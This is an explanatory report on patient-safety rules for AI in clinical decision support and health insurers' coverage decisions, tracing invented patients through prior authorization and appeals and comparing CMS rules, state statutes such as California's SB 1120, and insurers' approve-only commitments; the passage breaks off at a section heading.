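# Patient safety requirements for AI in clinical and insurance coverage decisions

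## How AI enters decisions about coverage and care

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help diagnose and treat patients, and health insurers use it to help decide which care they will pay for. Both uses can affect what happens to a patient. Patient safety requirements are the tests, human checks and ways of correcting errors meant to protect patients when these tools are used. This section follows the case of an American patient because most of the rules on insurers' tools are American.

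Ruth, an invented patient, is 81, lives alone, and has broken a hip. She has Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled Americans, through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers deliver the benefits. In traditional Medicare, the federal government would pay her hospital directly.

### From the hospital to the appeal

Software may have affected Ruth's care before she fell. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes insurers that use AI to identify members with costly conditions and suggest care to them. Sun Life, for example, uses it to find members with cancer and connect them to clinical trials.

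The first tool Ruth encounters at the hospital is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about care. Before surgery, staff record an electrocardiogram (ECG), and a program reads the trace and flags a possible low ejection fraction, meaning that her heart may pump out too little blood with each beat. Her doctor decides how to respond, and can order an ultrasound of the heart or look at the trace and conclude that the program is wrong. Insurers already pay for such tools. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* lists the billing codes, which cover ECG programs like the one used for Ruth, as well as programs that check images of the retina for disease or estimate blood flow from CT scans.

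After surgeons repair her hip, Ruth still cannot get to the bathroom alone, and her doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. Insurers check whether care is needed and covered before, during or after treatment, a practice called utilization management. The first check is prior authorization, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay. In 2026, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for a skilled nursing stay, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* from KFF, a health policy research organization.

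Somebody at the hospital has to write the request, and software can draft it from Ruth's record. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) describes a case study in which AI cut the time to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from an hour or two to ten minutes. The report is by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. The hospital also has to send the request. Federal rules give many insurers until January 1, 2027 to open a direct electronic channel for prior authorization, but few are ready, Heath reported in November (*Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, 2026).

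When the request arrives, a program at the insurer sorts it. If Ruth's details match the coverage criteria, the program may approve the stay immediately; if not, it sends the request to a nurse or physician. Approval depends on medical necessity, which means whether her condition justifies the service under the plan's coverage rules. Software that informs or makes that decision is a coverage algorithm, whether it uses fixed rules or AI. The states and insurers that told MACPAC they automate decisions said their tools only approve requests or refer them to a clinician. However, one state's system automatically rejects requests for administrative reasons, such as missing paperwork, and prompts the provider to resubmit.

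Suppose the insurer approves the admission. A model then compares Ruth with past patients and predicts a stay of 16 days. The prediction is based on people whose records resemble Ruth's, and it may not fit a woman with stairs at home and nobody to help her climb them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, told Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 that a prediction alone cannot justify a denial. The insurer has to look at the patient's own history, her physician's recommendations or her clinical notes.

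On day 14 the insurer reviews Ruth's case again while she is still receiving care, which is called concurrent review. The reviewer concludes that she no longer needs skilled nursing, and she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date payment will stop. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage on medical grounds is called an adverse determination, or "denial". A language model may well have drafted the explanation of the denial that Ruth reads.

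Medicare Advantage rules call for human review, which should mean that a qualified person examined the case and had the authority to depart from the AI output. Insurers told Senate investigators that a human makes every final denial. In July 2026, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare what it does to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing its clinicians. This question reflects a worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The senators also asked how many patients win an appeal against a notice like Ruth's and then receive another one.

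Ruth can appeal, which is one form of escalation, or passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority inside or outside the organization. Few patients do. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

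Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. About 22 of those denials led to an appeal, and all but one or two of the appeals succeeded. The 95 percent overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed. It can't be applied to all 120 denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But some of the 98 denials that nobody appealed were surely wrong too, a concern HHS OIG also raised. The figures cover all denials, whether people, software or both produced them, so they show that first decisions can be wrong but not that AI is the cause.

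### Rules, predictions and text

The programs along Ruth's path work in different ways. The oldest kind follows fixed if-then rules that people wrote in advance. It takes in structured facts, such as a diagnosis code and the service requested, and returns one of a few set results, such as "criteria met". The same facts always give the same result, and an auditor can find the rule responsible. Rules can still be badly wrong. A beneficiary advocate told MACPAC about a coding error in one state's algorithm that led to denials for large numbers of people.

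Developers train a predictive model on the records of earlier patients, and it learns which features went along with which outcomes. Given Ruth's age, diagnosis and test results, it produces a number, such as 16 days or a 70 percent chance that she will return to the hospital. The ECG program is also a predictive model, with an electrical trace as its input. The developers' choice of which outcome to predict matters a great deal. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a study of algorithms that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care had cost less because they had less access to it.

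Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions treats all the past denials as correct, including the wrongful ones.

Large language models are a type of generative AI, the broader class of models that produce new content. They take in text and produce text, so they can summarize a thick file of nursing notes, answer a question about a coverage manual, or draft a letter. Their characteristic fault is the hallucination, a fluent but false statement. Readers need to expect hallucinations to catch them, but when Mello and colleagues assessed tools at Stanford Health Care, they found that some of the staff who prepare coverage requests had very little idea of how generative AI works or where it fails.

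Some states combine these techniques, using generative AI to turn the free text of a request into structured data that a rule can then check. If the language model leaves out the line saying that Ruth needs two people to help her stand, the rule returns the wrong answer even though it works as intended.

### What the tool may do, and how it goes wrong

How much harm an error does depends heavily on what the insurer or hospital lets the output do.

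A tool that can only approve requests can still harm patients. If it approves a request wrongly, the insurer pays for care that Ruth did not need, and she spends weeks in a facility when she could have been at home. If it fails to approve a sound request, a person has to review it, and Ruth spends extra days in a hospital bed without the therapy she needs. This delay is easy to overlook because the request is eventually counted as an approval. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have complained of such delays in a federal test of AI in traditional Medicare.

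A tool that recommends denial can lead directly to a wrongful denial if the reviewer follows the recommendation. That harms the patient but appears as a saving in the insurer's accounts. This is why Mello and colleagues want insurers to give their closest scrutiny to any tool that could falsely signal that a request is not approvable. Insurers report far more interest in automating approvals. In a survey summarized in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12 percent to deny them. The two uses are not as distinct in practice, because a summary that leaves out the best evidence for Ruth's stay works much like a recommendation to deny, even if it isn't labeled as one.

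Other tools rank cases so that people know where to look first. These tools can raise false alarms or miss cases, and changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports results for a model that helps providers check bills before submission for items an insurer is likely to refuse. The test data held 139,615 billed items, of which the insurer had denied 46,101. Flagging the riskiest 20 percent would have caught 23,189 of those denials, with 4,734 needless reviews. Flagging 30 percent would have caught 30,565, with 11,319 needless reviews. The larger share adds 7,376 caught denials and 6,585 false alarms, and still misses about a third of all denials. A needless review by a provider wastes some staff time, but if an insurer ranks requests for extra scrutiny in the same way, a false alarm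 makes a patient with a sound request wait.

Finally, some tools advise a clinician, as the ECG program does. A false alarm may postpone Ruth's surgery for a heart scan that turns out normal. A missed diagnosis is worse and much harder to notice. Ruth gets a letter and a right to appeal when her insurer stops paying, but she gets neither when the program reads her failing heart as healthy, and the mistake may surface only when she collapses. Two tools with the same overall accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on how many of their errors are missed diagnoses.

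### Who oversees what in the United States

Different regulators can act on these errors, depending on who insures the patient and whether the software guides treatment or payment. KFF calls the federal standards fragmented, and few of them mention AI.

| Body | What it oversees | What it requires where AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | Medicare Advantage, traditional Medicare and, with the states, Medicaid | Medicare Advantage insurers must consider the individual patient, and a health professional must review medical denials. Medicaid rules do not address automation. |
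| State insurance regulators | Insurance sold under state law | Requirements vary by state; some states have laws on AI in utilization management. |
| Department of Labor | Private employers' health plans | Plans must give claims a "full and fair" review. No guidance explains what that means for AI. |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including those that use AI | The agency evaluates AI devices before they reach the market. Coverage algorithms fall outside this review, though some people have proposed including them. |

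The FDA oversees Ruth's ECG program, and CMS oversees her nursing stay. If she were 60 and still working, she might have much less protection. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs employer benefit plans, shields self-funded plans from most state insurance law, so a state law on AI denials would probably not protect these workers.

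### Four positions

Physicians' groups and a number of state legislatures hold that a clinician must make every denial, even when software prepared the file. Insurers argue that software should approve clear requests immediately, so that patients wait less and reviewers can spend their time on hard cases. Others, including Mello and colleagues, want evidence that a tool works before anyone relies on it and monitoring for as long as it is in use. The most demanding version of this position calls for a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Trump administration favors few new federal restrictions and a single national standard in place of state AI laws that it considers cumbersome.

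A person could hold more than one of these views. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials on clinical grounds, which is close to what the physicians' groups want. The disagreement is largely about facts. One question is whether coverage algorithms caused wrongful denials or insurers that already denied too much simply added software. Another is whether a reviewer who works quickly from a machine-written summary catches the machine's mistakes. It is also unclear whether a tool that passes its tests will do as well with patients like Ruth, and whether an appeal can repair the damage in time when so few patients file one. The dispute over a national standard depends on whether it would give people in self-funded plans protections they now lack or take away the ones that states have passed for everyone else.

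## The case for requiring a clinician to make every denial

Before Ruth's insurer decides that she no longer needs a nursing facility, software may have predicted her recovery, summarized her notes and drafted the denial letter. Many physicians and legislators accept these uses as long as a licensed clinician makes the decision to stop paying. Others would keep software out of denials altogether. State laws now reflect both views, and small differences in their wording determine how much patients benefit.

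### Why physicians want a person to decide

Medical necessity depends on facts about one person. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) argued to the state senate that insurers should leave denials to physicians because they can make "nuanced clinical judgments" about what a particular patient needs. A physician who knows about the stairs in Ruth's home can see why a 16-day estimate may be wrong for her.

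A wrong denial can also do more damage than a wrong approval. A wrong approval costs the insurer money and keeps Ruth away from home longer than necessary, but a wrong denial could send her home before she can reach the bathroom alone, and she may fall and break the other hip. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) reflects this difference by letting insurers use algorithms to approve requests but not to deny care on medical grounds without human review.

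Another argument for the requirement is that a clinician should answer for the decision. Tina Orwall, the Washington senator who sponsored that law, said that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have sworn to do no harm and AI systems have not, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Her law, however, also lets other licensed health professionals deny care within their scope of practice. Julie Willoughby, who sponsored Arizona's law, told Fox News that it puts "a doctor, not a computer" in charge of medical decisions. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* credits clinicians with the training, experience and "ethical responsibility" that such decisions need.

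The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body for US physicians, supported limits of this kind on insurers' use of AI in claims decisions at a meeting of the National Council of Insurance Legislators, according to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Industry representatives at the meeting called any model law premature. The document also reports that many consumer organizations want state insurance regulators to write a national model.

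These arguments support different rules. The argument from individual facts is about evidence, and a program that reads Ruth's whole record takes more of her circumstances into account than a physician who reads only the prediction. The argument from harm supports extra care before a denial, perhaps from a second reviewer or better software. Only the argument about answerability requires a licensed human. It is stronger than the talk of oaths suggests, because Ruth's doctor can call the clinician and ask why she thinks Ruth can manage the stairs, and a medical board can discipline that clinician.

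Some states make it possible to identify or speak with the person responsible for a denial. California requires a denial sent to a physician to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Arizona requires the medical director who made the denial to sign it, according to a bill summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025). The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) gives the patient's provider a right to discuss a medical denial with the reviewer responsible for it, and the provider can ask to have that conversation within three business days of the notice.

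### What Medicare and Medicaid require

A federal rule already imposes a version of this requirement on Medicare Advantage insurers. CMS issued the rule in 2023 and explained in February 2024 how it applies to software. According to KFF's summary, an insurer cannot decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances, such as the patient's history and physician's recommendations. A health professional with expertise relevant to the service must review each medical denial.

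Under the 2024 guidance, an insurer may use software to help it make coverage decisions, including a program that predicts how long Ruth will stay, as long as it reassesses her condition before it ends coverage. CMS also addressed the risk that a program could quietly change the standard. A tool may check a request against the insurer's published criteria, but the insurer can't use it to change those criteria over time or to apply unpublished ones.

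Neither the regulation nor the guidance limits how much weight a reviewer may give the prediction. A reviewer who glances at Ruth's notes and then follows the model has arguably considered her circumstances.

Later in 2024, CMS proposed further rules on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage insurers' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) notes that the final Medicare Advantage rule for 2026 left additional limits on AI to future rulemaking, and that states saw the delay as a chance to regulate AI themselves.

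When a private company manages a state's Medicaid benefits, federal regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service. That wording seems to bar software from making the final decision, but the regulations do not address how much of the preparation software may do. MACPAC, the Medicaid advisory commission, had issued draft recommendations on automation in prior authorization by May 2026. States can act before the federal government does by writing conditions into their contracts with these companies, such as a requirement to disclose when AI is used in prior authorization.

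### California's SB 1120, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Maryland and Washington later adopted much of its wording. The California law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer or its contractor uses to review medical necessity before, during or after treatment. It therefore covers both if-then rules and language models.

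Eleven clauses set conditions for the tool. Under clauses A and B, it must base its determination, "as applicable", on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances her provider presents and other relevant information in her record, and it may not rely solely on a group dataset. The effect on a length-of-stay model is less clear than it looks. The model learned from other patients, but it also uses the current patient's age and diagnosis, so its developer could argue that its output doesn't rely solely on group data.

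Clause C requires the tool's criteria to comply with state and federal law, including California's rules on how insurers develop clinical criteria. Clause D bars the tool from replacing health care providers' decisions.

Clauses E and F prohibit unlawful discrimination and require fair and equitable use. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) connects them to federal civil rights rules, which cover software for prior authorization and medical necessity review. Insurers that receive federal funds must keep checking these tools for discrimination and reduce the risk of it, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a test for finding it.

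Clauses G, H and I let regulators inspect the tool and require the insurer to disclose its use and oversight of the tool in written policies, which the public can request. The insurer must also review the tool's performance and outcomes "periodically" and revise it to maximize accuracy and reliability, but the statute sets no interval and no minimum accuracy. A patient can learn from the policies that her insurer uses such a tool, but not whether the tool played a part in her own case.

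Clause J limits the use of patient data to its stated purpose. Clause K requires that the tool "not directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". No tool could meet this standard if it is taken literally, because any program that reviews enough requests will eventually delay a justified one. The department's guidance repeats the clause without defining harm.

The central provision, which follows the lettered list, bars the tool from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" services on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

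Clause A of this provision awkwardly refers to the tool's own "determination", so the legislature evidently assumed that tools would determine something, and nothing in the statute expressly bars a tool from recommending a denial to the physician. The word "delay" is also awkward, because a program that fails to recognize a sound request and sends it to a queue has delayed care in the ordinary sense, even though the legislature seems to have wanted doubtful requests sent to a person.

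California already required a licensed reviewer before SB 1120, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill. SB 1120 added duties concerning the tool and made explicit that software cannot replace the reviewer. As written, the law lets the regulator fine a health plan for each failure and makes a willful violation a crime.

### How later laws word the rule

By August 2025, the AMA had counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care, and four states had enacted laws that year on insurers' use of AI. Nebraska's was part of a larger reform of prior authorization. The others were the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) and the Texas Legislature's S.B. 815. The laws that joined Washington's in 2026 include the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) and the Iowa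 Legislature's *House File 2635*. In the table below, the Illinois wording comes from KFF, Utah's from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), and Indiana's from RISE Health.

| State | Effective date | Operative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 1, 2025 | A tool "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services". |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 | An insurer's reviewers may not use an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". |
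| Nebraska, LB 77 | Approved June 4, 2025 | AI may not be the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. A physician makes the denial, or a clinical peer if the requesting provider is not a physician. |
| Illinois | Already enacted by April 2026 | Only a "clinical peer" may make a medical denial, and an "algorithmic automated process" may not be the only thing used. |
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | AI may not be the "sole means" to deny, delay or modify care. A licensed professional must consider the patient's history and circumstances. |
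| Arizona, HB 2175 | After June 30, 2026 | The medical director must review each medical denial individually, using "independent medical judgment", and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the initial review but may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. |
| Indiana, HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for downcoding a claim without a health professional's review. |
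| Alabama, SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | A licensed professional, competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's case, must make the denial. |
| Georgia, SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | AI may not issue a denial until a person conducts a review in which a clinical peer "participates". |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | The person making the denial must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. |

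Indiana's law applies at a different stage from the rest because it covers downcoding, which means paying a bill as if the provider had delivered a less expensive service. Downcoding usually happens after the patient has received the care. Illinois passed its own downcoding law in 2026, which requires human review of every such decision from January 1, 2028. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) also lists a broad Colorado law, effective January 1, 2027, that requires a qualified professional to review a medical denial before an insurer issues it.

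Short summaries of these laws can mislead. Georgia's enacted law is weaker than RISE Health's summary, which describes it as requiring review and approval by a licensed provider. The law requires a clinical peer to participate in the review and bars software from superseding the peer's judgment, but it expressly allows AI to take part in decision-making. An earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, would have barred insurers from making AI the sole basis of a denial, but legislators dropped that wording.

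Alabama's rule on group data is worded more strictly than those in California, Maryland and Washington, which bar tools from relying *solely* on such data. Alabama left out the word "solely", and insurers there must certify each year that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset to make determinations". Every predictive model learns from group data, so a strict regulator could use this clause against nearly all of them. I doubt that legislators intended that, and the law's enforcement provisions suggest a less strict purpose.

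Rules on disclosure, audits and review vary just as much. Nebraska insurers must tell the regulator, their network providers, every enrollee and the public whether they use AI in utilization review. Utah will require disclosure to the insurance department and on the insurer's website. Georgia and Iowa don't require any disclosure specific to AI. Regulators in Texas and Nebraska may audit an insurer's automated systems at any time, and Maryland's may inspect the tool itself. Washington makes insurers' policies and procedures for using AI subject to audit. Maryland requires a review of each tool's performance at least every quarter, while California, Washington and Alabama require only periodic review.

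Alabama also lets insurers meet most of these duties by having an authorized representative sign an attestation "based on reasonable reliance" on internal policies and outside vendors. The regulator can fine insurers up to $5,000, but only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice. It can also suspend or revoke an insurer's authority to operate.

States without a statute have often turned to a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026, according to KFF. The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance, and under it insurers should expect questions about how they validated, tested and audited their systems. The AMA points out that the bulletin is not enforceable as law. State statutes also face an uncertain future because the Trump administration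 wants Congress to override many state AI laws.

### One denial under three formulas

State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, so none of these statutes would help Ruth. Her sister Ann, also invented, is 62 and has a policy regulated by her state. Ann breaks a hip and goes to a nursing facility, where a model predicts that she will need 16 days. On day 14 the facility asks for another week. A program at the insurer writes a half-page summary and recommends denial. The summary omits a therapist's note that Ann needs two people to help her stand. A physician employed by the insurer reads the summary and clicks "agree" after forty seconds, without ever opening the record.

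Under a "sole basis" rule, as in Nebraska or Iowa, the insurer has a good defense because a qualified physician looked at the case and agreed, so the program's output was not the only basis for the decision. The phrase sets no minimum for the human contribution, so even a forty-second review could count. Nebraska requires the physician to have suitable training or expertise, which this physician may well have.

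Washington's "sole means" rule on AI would be just as easy to satisfy if it stood alone, but the reviewer must also evaluate the clinical issues by considering the provider's recommendation, Ann's history and her circumstances. This requirement gives Ann more protection than the better-known rule on AI. A physician who never opened the record would have trouble claiming to have met it, though the insurer might reply that the summary contained the history.

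The Texas formula, "wholly or partly", could be much stricter. If a program recommends a denial and a physician adopts the recommendation, then on a broad reading the program partly made the decision and the insurer broke the law. The bill's history suggests a narrower reading. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) barred only the use of AI as the "sole basis" of a denial. The *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 815* (2025) barred automated systems from helping to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" one. The enacted law keeps only "make" from that list.

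A court could infer that Texas legislators meant to let software recommend a denial as long as a person makes it. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025), written by supporters of the bill, likewise explains that the phrase requires a trained and qualified human reviewer to make the determination. On that reading, a reviewer who clicks to approve a denial after forty seconds would comply. The law also exempts "administrative support", and an insurer could argue that the summary qualifies.

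Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment, so the physician's click should not satisfy either law. She contributed no judgment of her own and relied only on a recommendation, which both laws forbid. Arizona's statute never mentions AI, so the same requirement applies if the recommendation came from a nurse, a contractor or a fixed rule. An earlier version, described in a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, would have explicitly prohibited AI denials. The change may have made the law more durable, because an insurer can't escape it by arguing that its program isn't AI.

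A violation would be hard to prove. The physician can say that she weighed the summary against her own experience and agreed with it, and Arizona's two new sections do not require her to record what she read or why she agreed. They also direct the medical director to review "the denial", which suggests that somebody or something else may have prepared it before her review.

Suppose instead that the physician opens the record, finds the therapist's note, and concludes after twenty minutes that Ann can get the help she needs at home. The physician denies the extra week and explains why. This denial satisfies the Nebraska, Washington and Arizona rules. It could still be illegal under the broad reading of the Texas law, because a program's recommendation contributed to it. The broad reading would therefore prohibit some careful decisions as well as the careless ones, while the narrow reading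 allows both.

### Does a signature secure an examination?

Critics can fairly object that these laws regulate who signs a denial and leave the quality of the review to the insurer. None of the provisions in the table sets a minimum review time, requires a log of the documents a reviewer opened, or makes insurers report how often reviewers reject a program's recommendation. An insurer could comply by hiring a few physicians and giving each hundreds of cases a day.

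Experience with Medicare Advantage gives the objection some support. A rule requiring a health professional to review medical denials was already in effect in June 2024. The inspector general's figures on skilled nursing requests from that month show that insurers still reversed nearly every denial that patients or providers appealed. Some reversals may have been due to new paperwork rather than a reviewer's mistake. Even so, requiring professional review did not prevent a large number of denials that insurers later reversed.

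Requiring a clinician to sign each denial still has some value, most obviously where nobody would otherwise examine the cases. The Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of using an automated process to deny claims in bulk, without assessing medical necessity in each one. According to KFF, the case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the affected patients, though it did not necessarily involve AI. A clinician requirement makes that practice clearly unlawful. It also means that a denial takes clinician time that an approval does not, although the difference is small if signing takes only forty seconds.

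Some of the statutes also regulate the review itself, beyond requiring a clinician's signature. California and Washington specify what the reviewer must consider. Alabama requires a reviewer who can evaluate the AI's conclusion as well as the medicine. Nebraska forbids insurers' review agents to accept payment based on the volume of denials or to reward or penalize individual reviewers for it, so a physician there should not lose a bonus by overruling the program. On appeal, Nebraska requires a physician who took no part in the original denial, has no financial interest in the outcome and considers all known clinical aspects of the case. These provisions do more to address the causes of hasty reviews than any statutory wording about AI does.

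Reporting could help regulators find insurers whose reviewers merely approve what the software proposes. Maryland insurers must report each quarter whether they used a software tool in making denials and how many denials they reversed on reconsideration. If the form linked the two, regulators could see whether insurers reverse AI-assisted denials more often than other denials. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI aided, according to the National Law Review. That percentage alone doesn't show how many of those denials were wrong.

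The requirement lacks a check on the clinician's examination of the file. Insurers' systems could record which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, and regulators with broad audit powers, such as those in Texas and Nebraska, could probably demand the records. This would expose the physician who never opened Ann's file, but not one who opened it and missed the therapist's note because the summary had already persuaded her. Researchers have studied this second problem in experiments on human reviewers.

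The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1385*, introduced in February 2026, addresses results more directly. It would require audits in which a licensed professional examines a patient's medical records and can question or override the tool's determination. Insurers would also have to evaluate what happened to patients' health after a tool's decisions, such as whether Ann fell after she went home, and use the findings to improve the tool.

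## The insurers' case for automating approvals

Insurers say publicly that a clinician should review every denial made on medical grounds. They argue for automating approvals, which are far more common, so that patients don't have to wait for someone to review their requests.

### Why insurers want faster approvals

Waiting for approval can itself harm patients, as it would harm Ruth in her hospital bed. Some of the best-known evidence comes from physicians, who more often criticize insurers. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* cites an AMA survey in which 24 percent of physicians reported serious consequences of prior authorization, including hospitalization, permanent impairment and death. The figure is based on physicians' reports and doesn't measure how many patients were harmed. It supports requiring prior authorization less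 often as much as it supports answering requests faster.

Insurers approve most of the requests that wait for prior authorization. AHIP, their main trade association, surveyed its members in October 2024 and reported the results in *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025). The insurers eventually approved 97 percent of requests for medical services in commercial plans and 98 percent in Medicare Advantage, but only about 20 percent in real time.

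Those approval rates make the insurers look slightly better than they are. They count decisions after final review, so a request that an insurer first denied and later approved counts as an approval. They also average over all services, and the inspector general's figures showed that insurers initially denied 12 percent of skilled nursing requests. KFF found that insurers' denial rates in 2025 ranged from 2 to 25 percent, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*.

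That range only weakly supports the complaint that human review is slow and inconsistent. Insurers cover different patients and use different criteria, so the range doesn't show that two reviewers would disagree about Ruth. Software would treat identical records the same way, but it would apply a bad rule just as consistently. AHIP mostly blames paperwork for the slowness. Providers send 45 percent of medical requests by phone, fax or mail, and many initial denials result from incomplete information.

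Insurers also argue that some care is wasteful or unsafe. AHIP's example is a patient with abdominal pain whose doctor orders a CT scan when an ultrasound would be cheaper and involve no radiation. In *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, Thornton (2026) says that up to 25 percent of American care is wasteful or harmful and that premiums would rise 5 percent annually without prior authorization. The 25 percent estimate in AHIP's own document is for spending, and it includes fraud, outdated technology and poor coordination between providers, which checking CT requests would do little to fix.

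The argument about waste is a reason to keep prior authorization, not a reason to automate it. It is also hard to reconcile with the approval rates. If insurers approve 97 percent of requests, the savings have to come from the other 3 percent or from requests that doctors never send because they expect a refusal. The insurers' best answer is that automation lets them keep the check while sparing most patients the wait.

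### How an approve-only system works

Suppose Ann's shoulder still hurts two months after her fall, and her doctor orders an MRI. Her insurer's criteria, invented for this example, call for an X-ray and six weeks of physical therapy first. An approve-only system would handle the request like this:

1. Software checks whether the scan needs approval at all. If it does, the software matches the request to Ann's membership record.
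2. It searches her medical record for the relevant facts, such as the date of the X-ray. A language model may do this if the facts are in free-text notes.
3. It compares those facts with each of the insurer's criteria.
4. If the record meets every criterion, the software approves the scan within minutes and nobody at the insurer looks at it.
5. If something is missing, unclear or contrary to the criteria, the software sends the request to a nurse or physician. That person can approve it or ask for more information, and only a clinician can deny it on medical grounds.

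One insurer quoted in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* said it built its model to approve a request or pass it to a human reviewer, and "NOT to deny authorizations".

Under this design, a software error can't deny care on its own. If the program overlooks Ann's therapy notes, a person can still find them. The insurer pays for wrong approvals, so it has a strong reason to look for them. It has less reason to look for sound requests that the program failed to approve, because the delay mainly harms patients.

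### How it can still shape a denial

An approve-only system increases the share of reviewers' cases that deserve denial. If 970 of 1,000 requests deserve approval and software immediately approves 80 percent of those 970, it clears 776 requests and leaves 224 for people to review, including the 30 that deserve denial. The share of reviewers' cases that deserve denial then rises from 3 percent to 13 percent. A reviewer who knows that the software has already approved the easy cases may start to assume that something is wrong with the rest, even though 194 of the 224 patients should still get their care.

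If the insurer keeps the same number of reviewers, they can give each remaining case more than four times as much attention. This is the most attractive part of the insurers' case, but it depends entirely on staffing. If the insurer cuts reviewers in proportion to the reduced caseload, automation speeds up easy approvals without improving decisions on hard cases.

Requests that a program doesn't approve aren't necessarily weak. It may fail to approve Ann's scan because her therapist faxed a handwritten note, or because her situation doesn't fit the criteria. Her reviewer may then see "therapy requirement not met" at the top of the screen and focus on that supposed gap before reading anything about Ann. Insurers told NAIC about tools that check whether records meet clinical criteria, and others that extract information from scanned documents for clinicians. One insurer was exploring AI summaries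 of clinical notes. Another said its clinicians must review and edit what the AI produces. An insurer could further lower the risk of misleading reviewers by labeling unconfirmed requirements "not found" and linking to the original pages.

The industry's public promises leave room for this influence. AHIP's document commits insurers to using AI for quicker approvals and "not for denials based on medical necessity without a clinician review". The last four words allow AI to contribute to a denial that a clinician then reviews. All the insurers in AHIP's survey said that they don't use AI or algorithms to deny requests on clinical grounds without such a review, but a highlighted box on the same page omits that condition and says they don't use AI for these denials. *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association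 (BCBSA), puts the heading "AI Limited to Approvals" over a commitment that never mentions AI. UnitedHealth has similarly defended nH Predict, its tool for estimating nursing stays, as a guide and not the basis for coverage decisions.

The commitment also covers only denials "based on medical necessity for clinical factors". An insurer could argue that it does not apply when software rejects a request because paperwork is missing, even though the patient goes without care either way.

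### What insurers told state regulators

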